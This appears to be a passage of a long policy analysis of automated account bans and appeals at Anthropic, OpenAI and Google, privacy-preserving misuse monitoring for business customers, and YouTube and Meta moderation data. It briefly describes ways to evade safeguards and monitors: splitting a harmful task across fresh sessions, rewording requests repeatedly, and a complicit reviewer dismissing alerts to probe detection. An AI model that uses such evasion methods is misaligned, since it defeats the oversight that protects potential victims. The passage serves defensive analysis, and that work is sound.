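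A ban can also be correct without preventing much harm. Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported location among its reasons for a ban, and someone who does that may only want help with homework. In the decision rule, p is the probability of harmful misuse, so a company would set p too high if it used the share of its bans that were correct under its own rules. The figures also count accounts rather than people, so the man who rotated through 29 Claude accounts could be counted as 29 bans.

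Anthropic's figures don't include the number of bans that software imposed by itself. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company uses classifiers for both detection and enforcement, but that doesn't show how often a person reviews a case before the company closes an account. Anthropic does break down its reports of child sexual abuse material by detection method. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 reports came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. A similar breakdown of bans would show which ones deserve the closest checking.

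### What a random audit would add

If Anthropic reviewed a random sample of 1,000 of its 11.4 million bans, including bans that nobody appealed, and found that 60 were wrong, the best estimate would be that 6% of all its bans were wrong, or about 680,000 accounts. The true share would probably be between 4.5% and 7.5%. One person spending ten minutes on each case could finish the review in about a month.

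The audit would also test the appeals process. If six of those 60 people had appealed and three had won, the second column of the table above would look more realistic than the first. Six appeals are too few to measure how often reviewers wrongly refuse an appeal, so the company would need a larger sample. It could also give a few hundred refused appeals to new reviewers and see how often they disagreed with the refusal.

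A single random sample would contain few of the rarer bans. If 1% of bans were for hacking, a sample of 1,000 would include only about ten of them, so the company should sample the bans for each reason separately. It might find that almost all its bans for bulk-created accounts were right but a third of its hacking bans were wrong. It should compare the break-even probability for hacking with the figure for hacking bans alone.

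The reviewers also shouldn't know which accounts the company has banned. Someone who knows that a monitor banned an account tends to look for a justification, so the sample should include some accounts that were never banned. Reviewers may still have to ask some users for evidence, such as a security tester's agreement with a client.

Outside auditors would need access to the same conversations, which raises privacy problems, and they may struggle to get it. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from the Appeals Centre, a European body that reviews social networks' decisions, states that in most suspension cases the platforms don't supply the content needed for an independent review.

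### Belo loses more than 60 accounts

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Business Today's *"Never put all your eggs in one basket," fintech CTO warns* (2026) quotes Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina: "We simply got an email, and that was it, goodbye Claude." According to index.vn, screenshots that Molina shared show that Anthropic's system had detected signs of a terms violation. The email didn't identify the violation, and nobody has published what triggered the ban.

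Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the staff lost their conversation histories, their connections to other software and the saved instructions they relied on for their daily work. They could appeal only through an online form. Belo prepared to move everyone to OpenAI's Codex, although Molina warned that switching between models isn't straightforward.

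Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours. By then, Molina's complaint had spread widely online, so it is unclear whether the appeal or the publicity got the accounts back. index.vn reports that Anthropic apologised briefly and called the detection a false positive, while NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* says only that the suspension was "deemed" a false positive. The suspension was probably a mistake, given how quickly Anthropic reversed it. One employee may still have broken a rule, but that would have been a poor reason to lock out the other 60 or so.

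The Belo case would also make Anthropic's totals harder to interpret. If Anthropic recorded each account separately, this one wrong decision added more than 60 bans and anywhere from zero to more than 60 successful appeals, depending on how the company recorded the reversal. An audit should therefore count wrong decisions as well as wrongly closed accounts.

### OpenAI suspends the wrong users

OpenAI made a similar mistake on 5 June 2026, and the evidence is firmer because the company announced it. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the company's notices. OpenAI began investigating login problems at 13:26 GMT. Nearly two hours later, it said "an issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. It didn't say what the issue was, so the cause could have been a misuse monitor or an ordinary software bug.

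At 16:09, OpenAI reported that all the affected services had fully recovered, but some users were still suspended. OpenAI said at 19:09 that it had restored their access, though two hours later it was still finding more affected users. It closed the incident the next morning, 16 hours and 50 minutes after the first notice.

The error affected subscriptions and credits as well as logins, and OpenAI emailed the people concerned. It didn't announce how many there were.

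OpenAI corrected this mistake centrally, without waiting for each user to appeal. Central correction is the right way to handle a fault that affects many people at once, because the company can find all of them, including those who would never have complained. But it can also make appeal figures look better than they should. For example, a company could wrongly suspend 100,000 people, restore them all the same evening and record no successful appeals.

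### Google locks an account during an ID check

A developer called Noah lost a Google account on 28 November 2026 while trying to use Antigravity, Google's app for coding with AI agents, Sharma reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026). He said that the app required an ID check before he could use its models, and that Google banned the account while he was trying to complete the check.

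According to *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026), Google notified Noah that someone seemed to have used his account together with others to break its rules, and that a bot might have created it. Noah later suggested that he had set off the system by activating a trial after not using the account for a long time.

Google restored the account within a day and called the ban "a mistake on our part". It blamed automated systems that look for hijacked or abusive accounts. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirming that account security signals caused the ban, not the use of Antigravity. Noah probably lost little, since this was his secondary account and Google says a temporary lock doesn't delete emails, photos or files.

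An old account that suddenly starts a free trial could well belong to someone who collects accounts to abuse trials. But if Noah's description is right, Google was already checking his identity, and he couldn't use Antigravity's models until he passed. Google could have waited for the result with little risk of harm through Antigravity, and it would have learned much more about whether he was a real person.

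Google's main remedy is to let more users unlock their accounts with a code sent to their phone. It began expanding this on 1 December, and Pichai said people would be able to fix such problems "in seconds".

In the earlier junk mail example, a wrongful hold cost $50 and a malicious account did $20 of damage, so the break-even probability was 71%. Suppose that 95% of legitimate users can clear a hold with a text message, which takes 10 cents' worth of their time, and the rest still lose $50. The average cost of a wrongful hold falls to about $2.60, and the break-even probability falls to about 12%. If half the spammers can also get a phone number and unlock their accounts, a hold prevents only $10 of harm on average, and the break-even probability rises to about 21%, still far below 71%.

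Text messages work best when the monitor flags an account as possibly run by a bot or a thief, because the question is who controls the account. They are less useful when it flags a user as possibly planning an attack, since a real attacker can also receive a text. Users whose phones are lost or stolen need another way to get back into their accounts.

Google said that mistakes happen in rare cases but gave no figure. For a service with a billion accounts, wrongly locking one in 100,000 would still affect 10,000 people.

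### Complaints that nobody has confirmed

These three cases have some confirmation, either from the company or from its decision to restore access. Many more complaints rest on one person's word. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a forum user called alpinisme writes that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up to suspension emails. Each email looked personal, so alpinisme first searched their own recent activity for a cause. They realised that Anthropic had suspended everyone, including the administrators, only when colleagues compared messages. More than a day after submitting the form, they had heard nothing.

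besthub.dev describes a firm that lost all 110 of its accounts and waited at least 36 hours for an answer. Its API keys reportedly went on generating charges, and a renewal invoice arrived the next day. If the keys still worked, the ban locked out the staff without stopping a thief who had one of the keys.

According to Sharma, the developer Ed Andersen says Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone, which stopped his advertising income and suspended earnings from his YouTube channel. Andersen didn't say he had lost his whole Google account, though many people who shared his post thought he had.

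EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collects reports from 7 November, including some from people who paid $200 a month and said they could no longer reach their saved chats. Even if accurate, these reports don't establish a mistake, because closing a shared account may be correct if the users broke the terms by sharing it.

Other users may have been suspended because of their nationality. Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, told Tech Times UK that Anthropic had suspended them after identity checks (*Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans*, 2026). Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, whether the bans were mistakes depends on Anthropic's rules on Russians living abroad, and an appeal that only confirmed the person's identity wouldn't help.

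A company can also lift a ban without having made a mistake. In early 2026, Google cut off people who had connected Antigravity to outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Google's terms allow this. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Varun Mohan, a Google executive, said these users had lost access only to Antigravity. It also reports that several users replied that they had lost other services, and that one posted a notice that Google had disabled his entire account.

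Google later moved to lift the bans, and a post in *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a thread on its developer forum, announced a "system-wide automated unban" for everyone affected. The unban seems to have missed some users. *Unresolved outlier after early-March appeals* (2026) describes an account that was still suspended on 20 April after several appeals, even though its user had disconnected all outside tools. Many of the users affected had probably broken the terms, so counting each lifted ban as an error would overstate Google's mistakes.

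### Does it help to complain in public?

Noah's post reached millions of people, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind promised to fix the problem. In April, Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, for suspicious activity. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger’s account* (2026) reports that he got his account back within hours, after he posted about the ban and an Anthropic engineer publicly offered to help. Sharma points out that most people have only the appeal form.

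The contrast with the agricultural firm isn't a fair test, because people who get their accounts back quickly through the form have little reason to write about it. The complaints online therefore come mostly from those still waiting. A company could settle the question by publishing its typical response times and counting cases that began on social media separately.

If publicity does speed up reviews, the companies are reviewing cases in the wrong order, since the person with the most urgent case may have no followers. The companies could ask on the appeal form how many people the ban affects and whether it has stopped a live service. Some people would exaggerate, but the companies can check the answers against the account's past traffic.

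### What an account is worth

Belo's staff used Claude for their own work. If each of 60 employees lost two hours of work worth $30 an hour, the ban cost $3,600. If misuse would have caused $100,000 of harm, the ban was worthwhile only if the probability of misuse was above about 3.5%. The threshold for the $50 hold in the first worked example was 0.05%.

Molina concluded that companies should keep several AI providers. That may be sensible, but a second subscription for everyone is expensive. At $20 a month for 60 people, it costs $14,400 a year, four times what the ban cost in this example. If a two-week ban cost $3,600 for each of ten working days, the chance of such a ban would have to be above 40% a year for the second subscription to pay for itself. A company like Belo could spend less by keeping copies of important instructions and conversations and opening a pay-as-you-go account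 elsewhere, which costs almost nothing until someone uses it.

A business whose own product runs on the model should pay for more, because an outage affects its customers too.

Backups reduce the damage from a wrong ban, which lowers the break-even probability and makes it easier to justify acting before review. But customers pay for the backups that let the provider make more mistakes. A company that counted only the damage left after its customers had protected themselves would underestimate the cost of its bans.

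Losing a Google account can be worse than losing access to Claude or Codex, because people also use their Google accounts for email, photos and resetting passwords for other services. After Noah's ban, several developers said they would not use Google's AI products with their main accounts. Fear of a ban made even people whom Google would never have banned less willing to use its models.

Google says it normally warns people who break the rules for Gemini or Antigravity, then disables only that service. Andersen wants Google to block individual services in other cases too. This makes sense when someone misuses a model, because taking away their photos doesn't make the model safer. It works less well when Google suspects a thief has taken over an account, because the thief can read the owner's email and reset their other passwords. Briefly locking the whole account then protects the owner.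 If a payment looks suspicious, Google could hold the money but let the user's videos keep earning.

### Reasons, a human reviewer and the user's data

Banned customers mostly want to know what they did wrong, reach a person and get their work back. PulseAugur's *Anthropic faces EU scrutiny over arbitrary account suspensions* describes a user collecting cases from European customers in the hope of getting accounts restored and securing human oversight. European law gives some people the right to know the reasons for automated decisions and to contest them, and Uber drivers have used these rights in court.

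Detailed reasons for a ban can help abusers. If Google announced that long inactivity followed by a free trial triggers a ban, someone with a thousand fake accounts would log in to each one every week. But a company can say what it suspects without describing the signals it detected. Noah's notice mentioned linked accounts and a possible bot, so he knew he had to show he was a real person. Belo was told only that it had supposedly broken Anthropic's terms, which gave it nothing specific to respond to.

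A notice to a business could name the broad rule, the date and the employee whose account triggered the flag. An administrator could then check that person's work and explain it. If the administrator might be the attacker, the provider could name only the rule until a reviewer has looked at the case. Stating the reason would also make audits easier, because reviewers could check whether it was true.

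Having a person review every appeal is affordable. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 64 people working full-time for six months. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans beforehand would take about 1,800 people over the same period. The real number would be lower because many obvious spam accounts would need only a few seconds, but the difference is still large enough to make automatic bans with good appeals attractive when the stakes are low. The figures don't justify closing a 60-person company's accounts without human review. An AI company could have a person check every ban that affects more than ten paying users without adding many cases.

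The person who reviews an appeal must be able to overrule the monitor and must see more than its score. Otherwise, the appeal only repeats the first decision. The reviewer should also see the user's explanation, because the user may know something that the stored conversations don't show.

The companies have met some of the demands for data. Anthropic's export option saves most banned users from losing everything, but it doesn't restore the connections to other software that Belo's staff relied on. It also comes after the ban, when a business may have customers waiting. There is little reason to make banned customers win an appeal before getting their files back, unless the files themselves are dangerous or stolen.

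## Monitoring business data that the provider's staff may not read

An employee at an AI company can settle many appeals by reading the banned user's conversations. Some business customers' contracts forbid this. A bank, hospital or law firm may use a model on account records, patients' files or privileged legal advice, and the law may limit who can see them. Software then has to assess the case first, even if the harm is slow enough that a person would have had time to review it.

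Many of these customers have zero data retention, so the provider doesn't store their prompts and replies after answering a request. Even then, Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results so that it can enforce its usage policy. Zero data retention also has exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, because the law requires it to report such material.

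### Misuse spread over several conversations

If the provider discards each conversation, its monitor can assess only one at a time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is ordinary by itself, but together they could be the start of an attack. A manager securing the company's own systems might also ask both.

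In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested how much splitting up a task helps an attacker. They divided two harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts and tried them on nine models. An attempt succeeded if it produced at least half of what the task required. When all the parts were in one request, 18.7% of attempts succeeded. This rose to 26% when the parts were spread over one conversation, and to 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. For two of the models, splitting the task made no real difference. The experiment doesn't show how many of these attempts a provider's account monitoring would have caught, but a monitor can connect separate sessions only if it keeps some record of them.

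This was Anthropic's reason for requiring 30 days of data retention when it released Claude Fable 5 in June, even for customers who had zero data retention with its older models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same request hundreds of times, hoping some version will get past the safeguards. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they did.

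A 30-day record can also miss slow attacks. If an attacker waits five weeks between steps, the record never holds two steps at once unless the monitor flags the first.

In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule.

### Two designs that keep the provider's staff out

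OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. In both systems, software examines related conversations together, and the provider's staff can't read those conversations. Neither company designed its system for ordinary consumer accounts.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
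|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | On systems the customer controls; OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer, including for data stored by OpenAI | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| What the provider's staff learn | The category and severity of an alert | Not the content; Anthropic hasn't said whether they learn of the alert |
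| Who reviews a flag | The customer investigates, and OpenAI decides whether to act | The customer's staff |
| What happens to access | OpenAI may restrict it, and the customer may appeal | Anthropic hasn't explained |

Anthropic's system checks a rolling window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen customer login details. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the system then creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team collects it from the company's cloud storage or feeds it into its existing security alert software. The team can then look up the conversations in its own records.

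OpenAI's system gives the customer the full alert and gives OpenAI a much shorter one. OpenAI can use the shorter alert to decide whether to act against the customer, but its staff can't open the conversations, even flagged ones.

Encryption keeps the provider's staff out only if the monitoring software can use the customer's key and the staff can't. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, names some technologies that could achieve this. Confidential computing processes data inside protected hardware that the machine's operator can't look into. Remote attestation lets a computer prove which program it is running, so a customer could release its key only to a program the customer had approved. Tetali lists software updates among the difficulties. A new version of the monitor could pass on more data than the old one did, so the customer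 would have to check every update or trust someone else to check it.

### The state of the two roll-outs

OpenAI said it would begin rolling out its system and publish a technical paper in September. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published the paper or announced the start of the roll-out. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out in August that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's main claim without that paper. Microsoft and the data company Databricks were among the early testers, so a few customers may know more.

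Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November. It works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and support for Microsoft's is still to come. When customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's managed version, the cloud company runs the monitoring and keeps the data.

Customers give up some features. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that they can't submit large batches of requests for later processing or use the agents that Anthropic hosts. They also pay their cloud company for the storage.

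Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention until the new system is ready for them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, this arrangement ends on Amazon's cloud on 31 December 2026. A bank that hasn't switched to the new system by then may have to choose between letting Amazon store its traffic for up to 30 days and giving up the models.

Even under a "zero" retention arrangement, Anthropic may keep the prompts and replies from a flagged session for up to two years. It isn't clear whether this exception applies to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic says it keeps no copy once the data reaches the customer's storage, but if the exception applies, it could keep the conversations that a customer under suspicion most wants to protect. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* sensibly advises buyers to ask whether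 the provider keeps logs, metadata and safety signals as well as prompts.

### The customer as its own reviewer

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 businesses helped design the system, and many of them wanted any human reviewers to be their own employees, who are already trained and permitted to read confidential material. If a bank let another company store the data, it would have to notify its customers and change contracts. Wells Fargo says its teams can use the most capable models safely because it controls its own logs while Anthropic runs the detection. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but their reasons are believable. A safeguard also has a drawback if it keeps banks and hospitals from using a model at all.

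The customer's staff may also be better reviewers. They may know that a burst of strange traffic was a security test the company had ordered, which Anthropic's staff might need days to establish. If someone has stolen the company's API key, or one of its agents has broken into a database without permission, the company is a victim and has a strong reason to act. It can cancel the key or stop the agent without losing the rest of its access.

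All this depends on the customer being honest. If the person who receives the flag is the attacker, the system has warned them. They can dismiss the case, change their methods and see whether the next attempt is flagged.

Suppose the monitor correctly flags 100 cases of misuse. In 80 of them the customer is a victim, and the customer's reviewers stop 90% of these. In the other 20, the reviewer is involved or protecting someone who is, and stops none. The customers stop 72 of the 100 cases. If the provider's staff could read the conversations and stopped 90%, they would stop 90. With the older kind of zero data retention, the monitor couldn't have connected the conversations, so it might have missed nearly all of these cases. The new designs could therefore be a large improvement on what many businesses had before June and still be weaker than the 30-day rule. The 20 cases with a complicit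 reviewer could also include the most dangerous ones.

An honest company may also dismiss a flag because acting on it is expensive. Suppose stopping an agent would cost a company $20,000 if the agent were harmless, and the agent would do $1 million of damage to another business if it were attacking. Counting everyone's losses, the company should stop the agent once the probability of an attack passes about 2%. But if the company expects to pay only $50,000 of that damage, its break-even probability is about 29%. A reviewer who puts the chance at 10% would serve the company by letting the agent continue. Making the company pay for all the damage would remove the difference, if someone could trace the attack back to the company. A company can also have its flags reviewed by staff who don't answer to the managers whose project would stop.

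Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the queue of alerts. A large bank has security staff on duty all night, but a small software firm may not see a Friday evening alert until Monday, by which time an attacker with the firm's key could have copied everything. Review can still be delayed, and the provider no longer controls how long it takes. Anthropic still runs the classifiers that block single requests as they arrive, so the attacker would at least have to get past those.

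### Deciding an appeal without the evidence

Suppose OpenAI receives a signal that a law firm may be using its account for severe hacking, and suspends the account. OpenAI's staff can't see that the firm was analysing stolen files for a client who had been hacked. The firm can explain this and offer to share the conversations, but it chose zero data retention to protect them, and it may need its client's permission to hand them over. If the client refuses, the firm can't use the evidence on its own computers to prove its innocence.

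If no one will review the case, a wrongful suspension could last indefinitely, so an automated signal alone is a poor basis for a ban. A suspension that expires automatically, as OpenAI's seven-day cybersecurity suspensions do, at least limits the harm. For a moderate alert, the provider could first switch the account to a weaker model and ask the customer to explain the activity.

A guilty customer can choose what to share, so it could send OpenAI only the harmless half of a conversation, or edit the text. OpenAI could detect edits by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each exchange, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but no longer matches if anyone changes it. Numbering the fingerprints would also reveal missing exchanges. An outside reviewer whom both sides trust, bound by the same confidentiality rules as the customer's lawyers, could then read the complete record and report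 only a verdict. OpenAI hasn't said whether it plans anything like this, though Tetali names appeals as one of the unsolved challenges.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system that detects misuse without retaining business data can be built, but that verification is the hard part. He adds that zero data retention moves the burden of investigating to the customer.

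AWS can act on a possible violation on Amazon Bedrock without reading the customer's data. When its monitors find one, AWS may email the customer to ask what it is doing, and may suspend a customer that doesn't answer. This gives an honest business a chance to explain before it loses access. But a business that misses the email may be suspended even though it did nothing wrong, and an attacker may keep its access by giving a plausible explanation.

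Anthropic has explained less about what happens after a flag. It says that after an alert the customer's "people take it from there", but not whether they must respond by a deadline or whether Anthropic would find out if they repeatedly ignored severe alerts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that under the temporary arrangement its usage rules and enforcement systems still apply, and that it may withdraw zero data retention in response to misuse. It has not described the conditions for suspension or an appeals process under the permanent system. Alerts that can't lead to suspension give a dishonest customer little to fear, but if Anthropic can suspend customers on the basis of these alerts, it faces the same problem as OpenAI.

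Neither company has explained how well its system can connect misuse across customers. The activist who used stolen API keys mixed attack traffic with the key owners' own traffic. If each owner is alerted only about its own key, they might all cancel their keys without anyone recognising that the attacks were part of one campaign. OpenAI might notice if twenty customers set off the same kind of alert on the same day, but the alerts' category and severity wouldn't show that the same person was behind them.

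The companies also haven't published how often these monitors are wrong, and it may be hard for them to find out. Anthropic doesn't use the stored conversations to train its classifiers, so a classifier that wrongly flags a bank's routine fraud research could keep flagging it. Customers could mark each alert as "confirmed" or "false alarm" without revealing any content, but guilty customers would choose "false alarm" and make the monitor look less accurate than it is. The companies could check those reports against results from test accounts, where their own staff play both attackers and honest customers and can read all the conversations.

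## YouTube in 2020 and Meta since 2025: moderation with fewer people

In 2020 YouTube lost many of its reviewers for a few months when the pandemic sent them home. Until then, software had found most of the suspicious videos, and people had usually decided whether to remove them. That spring YouTube let the software remove many more videos without human review, and in the autumn it said it was bringing the reviewers back. YouTube publishes figures on removals and appeals every quarter, so the episode is a rough natural experiment in automated action. An AI company can be without reviewers for much longer, since a contract can keep them away from a customer's data for years.

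Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a change that looks more permanent in 2026, when it gave AI more power to decide who loses an account and to handle appeals.

### The choice YouTube made

YouTube had about 10,000 people checking content. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that in a normal quarter they cleared millions of videos that software had flagged. With far fewer reviewers, the company chose to let the software remove videos that nobody had checked, accepting that it would lose some harmless ones. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos online.

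YouTube lowered its accuracy standard most for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The software took down some dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that might have endangered children.

The company also reduced the harm from mistaken removals. Normally a removal can bring a strike, which stops the channel from posting for a week, and three strikes within 90 days close the channel. During the pandemic, YouTube gave no strike for a video removed without human review unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules.

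Both choices fit the decision rule. Suppose a wrong removal costs the uploader $20, a strike costs another $80, and a rule-breaking video does $30 of harm while it waits for a reviewer. If removal comes with a strike, the software should act alone only when the probability of a violation is above 77%. Without the strike, the threshold is 40%, and it falls to about 4% if the video would do $500 of harm. It was therefore reasonable to accept many more wrong removals when enforcing rules against terrorism than when enforcing rules against bad language.

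### What the appeals show

The figures for late 2019 come from Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). For the next two quarters, the removal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, the appeal figures from MyJoyOnline, and the reinstatement figures from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The last row comes from YouTube's *Appeals*, as it stood in March 2025.

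| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Overturn rate | Share of removals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% | 0.4% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | about 161,000 | 49% | 1.4% |
| A later quarter, with reviewers back | 9.5 million | 482,453 | 72,301 | 15% | 0.8% |

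The first row is approximate. YouTube later corrected some of the reinstatement figures for that quarter. It also corrected its appeal figures, which had included appeals against other measures such as age limits.

YouTube removed 5.3 million more videos in the second quarter of 2020 than in the first, while appeals rose by about 159,000 and reinstatements by about 120,000. If the other 6.1 million removals in the second quarter led to as many appeals and reinstatements as the first quarter's removals did, uploaders won three quarters of the additional appeals. The extra removals were therefore probably much less accurate than the usual ones.

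It is much harder to estimate how many of these removals were wrong. The software made 120,000 additional mistakes if every wronged uploader appealed and won, and about 4 million if the people who appealed were typical of everyone affected. Uploaders appealed 2.7% of removals before the change and 2.9% during it, a surprisingly small rise if mistakes had become so much more common. The lack of strikes may explain this, since an uploader who has lost one video but can still post has little reason to appeal.

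Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first detected 95% of the removed videos. YouTube puts the share at 96.5% for the later quarter, when people were back at work. The share only measures how often software noticed a video first, and a person may still have decided to remove it.

### What else changed that spring

More people were using YouTube. According to YouTube (2021), total viewing time rose by 25% in the first quarter of 2020, and the number of daily live streams rose by 45% in the first half of the year. The company also adopted a Covid-19 misinformation policy in May, so some of the extra videos it removed may have been ones that its rules would have allowed in January.

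Removal totals also vary a lot without a pandemic. The Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020) notes that YouTube removed about 9 million videos in the same quarter of 2019. Removals rose 27% from that quarter, compared with 87% from early 2020. The jump in the overturn rate is better evidence than the rise in removals, because more uploads alone wouldn't make each removal less accurate. But YouTube had assigned extra staff to appeals, and they may have been more willing to reinstate videos. A video removed in March could also count as a second-quarter reinstatement if it was restored in April.

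The appeals data also doesn't show how much harm the extra removals prevented. YouTube measures this by having reviewers check a sample of watched videos and estimate what share of all views goes to videos that break its rules. But YouTube had too few reviewers to finish the sample in the last two weeks of March and the first two of April 2020, so the measure is least reliable for the weeks when the experiment began.

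Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that over half of the removed videos had no views, and he credited the machines (Low 2020, *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation*). But in YouTube's own log, among removed videos that software had flagged first, the share with no views was 80.5% in the same quarter of 2019 and 64.7% at the end of that year. Mohan's figure covers all removals, but software had found 95% of those, so the two measures are comparable, and his figure is not evidence that removing videos without human review made the process faster.

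Facebook seems to have made the opposite choice. Tubefilter reports that Facebook's removals of suicide-related content dropped by 79%, and its removals for child sexual abuse by almost half. Unless users posted far less of this material, Facebook left much more of it online. YouTube's mistakes are easier to count than Facebook's because people could appeal when YouTube removed their videos. When Facebook left up a post encouraging suicide, there was no removal for anyone to appeal.

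### Why the reviewers came back

Mohan said in September 2020 that machines were good at finding videos that might be harmful but often not so good at deciding what to remove. He thought people made more nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. In these areas a video's meaning often depends on who is speaking and why, since a news report and a propaganda film can contain the same footage.

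YouTube also needs reviewers' decisions to train its software, so without them the software may become less accurate as people post new kinds of video. YouTube says its software now acts alone only when it is highly confident, and that people review the rest.

The experiment tested the software available in 2020. Claire Wardle of First Draft, a group that worked on misinformation, told the Financial Times at the time that AI was a long way from making sense of a rambling three-hour conspiracy video. Today's language models are far better at that, and Meta says its AI now makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

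### Meta's count of its own mistakes

Meta was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024. The following month, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats that estimate. That estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, far better than the 8% of the monitor in the first worked example. But if Meta removed 3 million posts a day, 300,000 to 600,000 of those removals would be mistakes.

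Meta decided to limit its proactive searches mainly to illegal and high-severity violations, and to wait for a user's report before acting on many milder ones. By its own measures, mistakes in the US fell by about half within a quarter, while violating content remained about as common as before in most areas. If those measures are accurate, many of the removals Meta stopped making had prevented little harm. But by the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity had risen, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*.

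The same source gives Meta's precision for that quarter as above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, with at least 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta prefers to report that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. These figures can all be true because almost all posts are harmless and Meta leaves them up. The 0.1% describes the risk to an average post. For someone whose post has been removed, the more relevant figure is the share of removals that were mistaken, which is roughly one in ten.

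A bug can also raise the error rate quickly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that false positives more than doubled for a short time in late 2025, and attributes the increase to a bug.

### Banned for alleged child exploitation

Those figures concern posts, but in 2025 many people lost whole accounts, and Meta accused some of them of sexually exploiting children. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 users contacted the broadcaster about bans they considered wrong. Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook Groups in June but denied a wider problem.

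A 21-year-old in Texas lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks. Nobody told her which post had caused the suspension, and she could only guess that the software had mistaken her and a friend, who were wearing bikini tops, for children. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised the case. A man with advanced lung cancer was banned for 12 days over alleged cybersecurity violations and lost the private groups where patients shared advice about treatment.

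These reports come from the users themselves, and a company may reverse a ban because a reporter asked about it, even if the ban was correct. In one case, though, Meta admitted it was wrong. In May it banned a former London teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, for child exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked about him, Meta banned him again, this time on Facebook too. He got his Facebook account back within two days but was still locked out of Instagram.

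In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. Even if 98% of those removals were right, Meta would have wrongly accused the owners of 12,700 accounts. Some of the people who spoke to the BBC feared a visit from the police. The harm from a wrong ban, C, therefore includes much more than the lost account, and restoring the account doesn't undo the fear.

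The software can also correctly flag an account whose owner did nothing wrong. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report about Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. As with a stolen API key, the company needed to cut off the hackers and then return the accounts to their owner.

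### Known images and new ones

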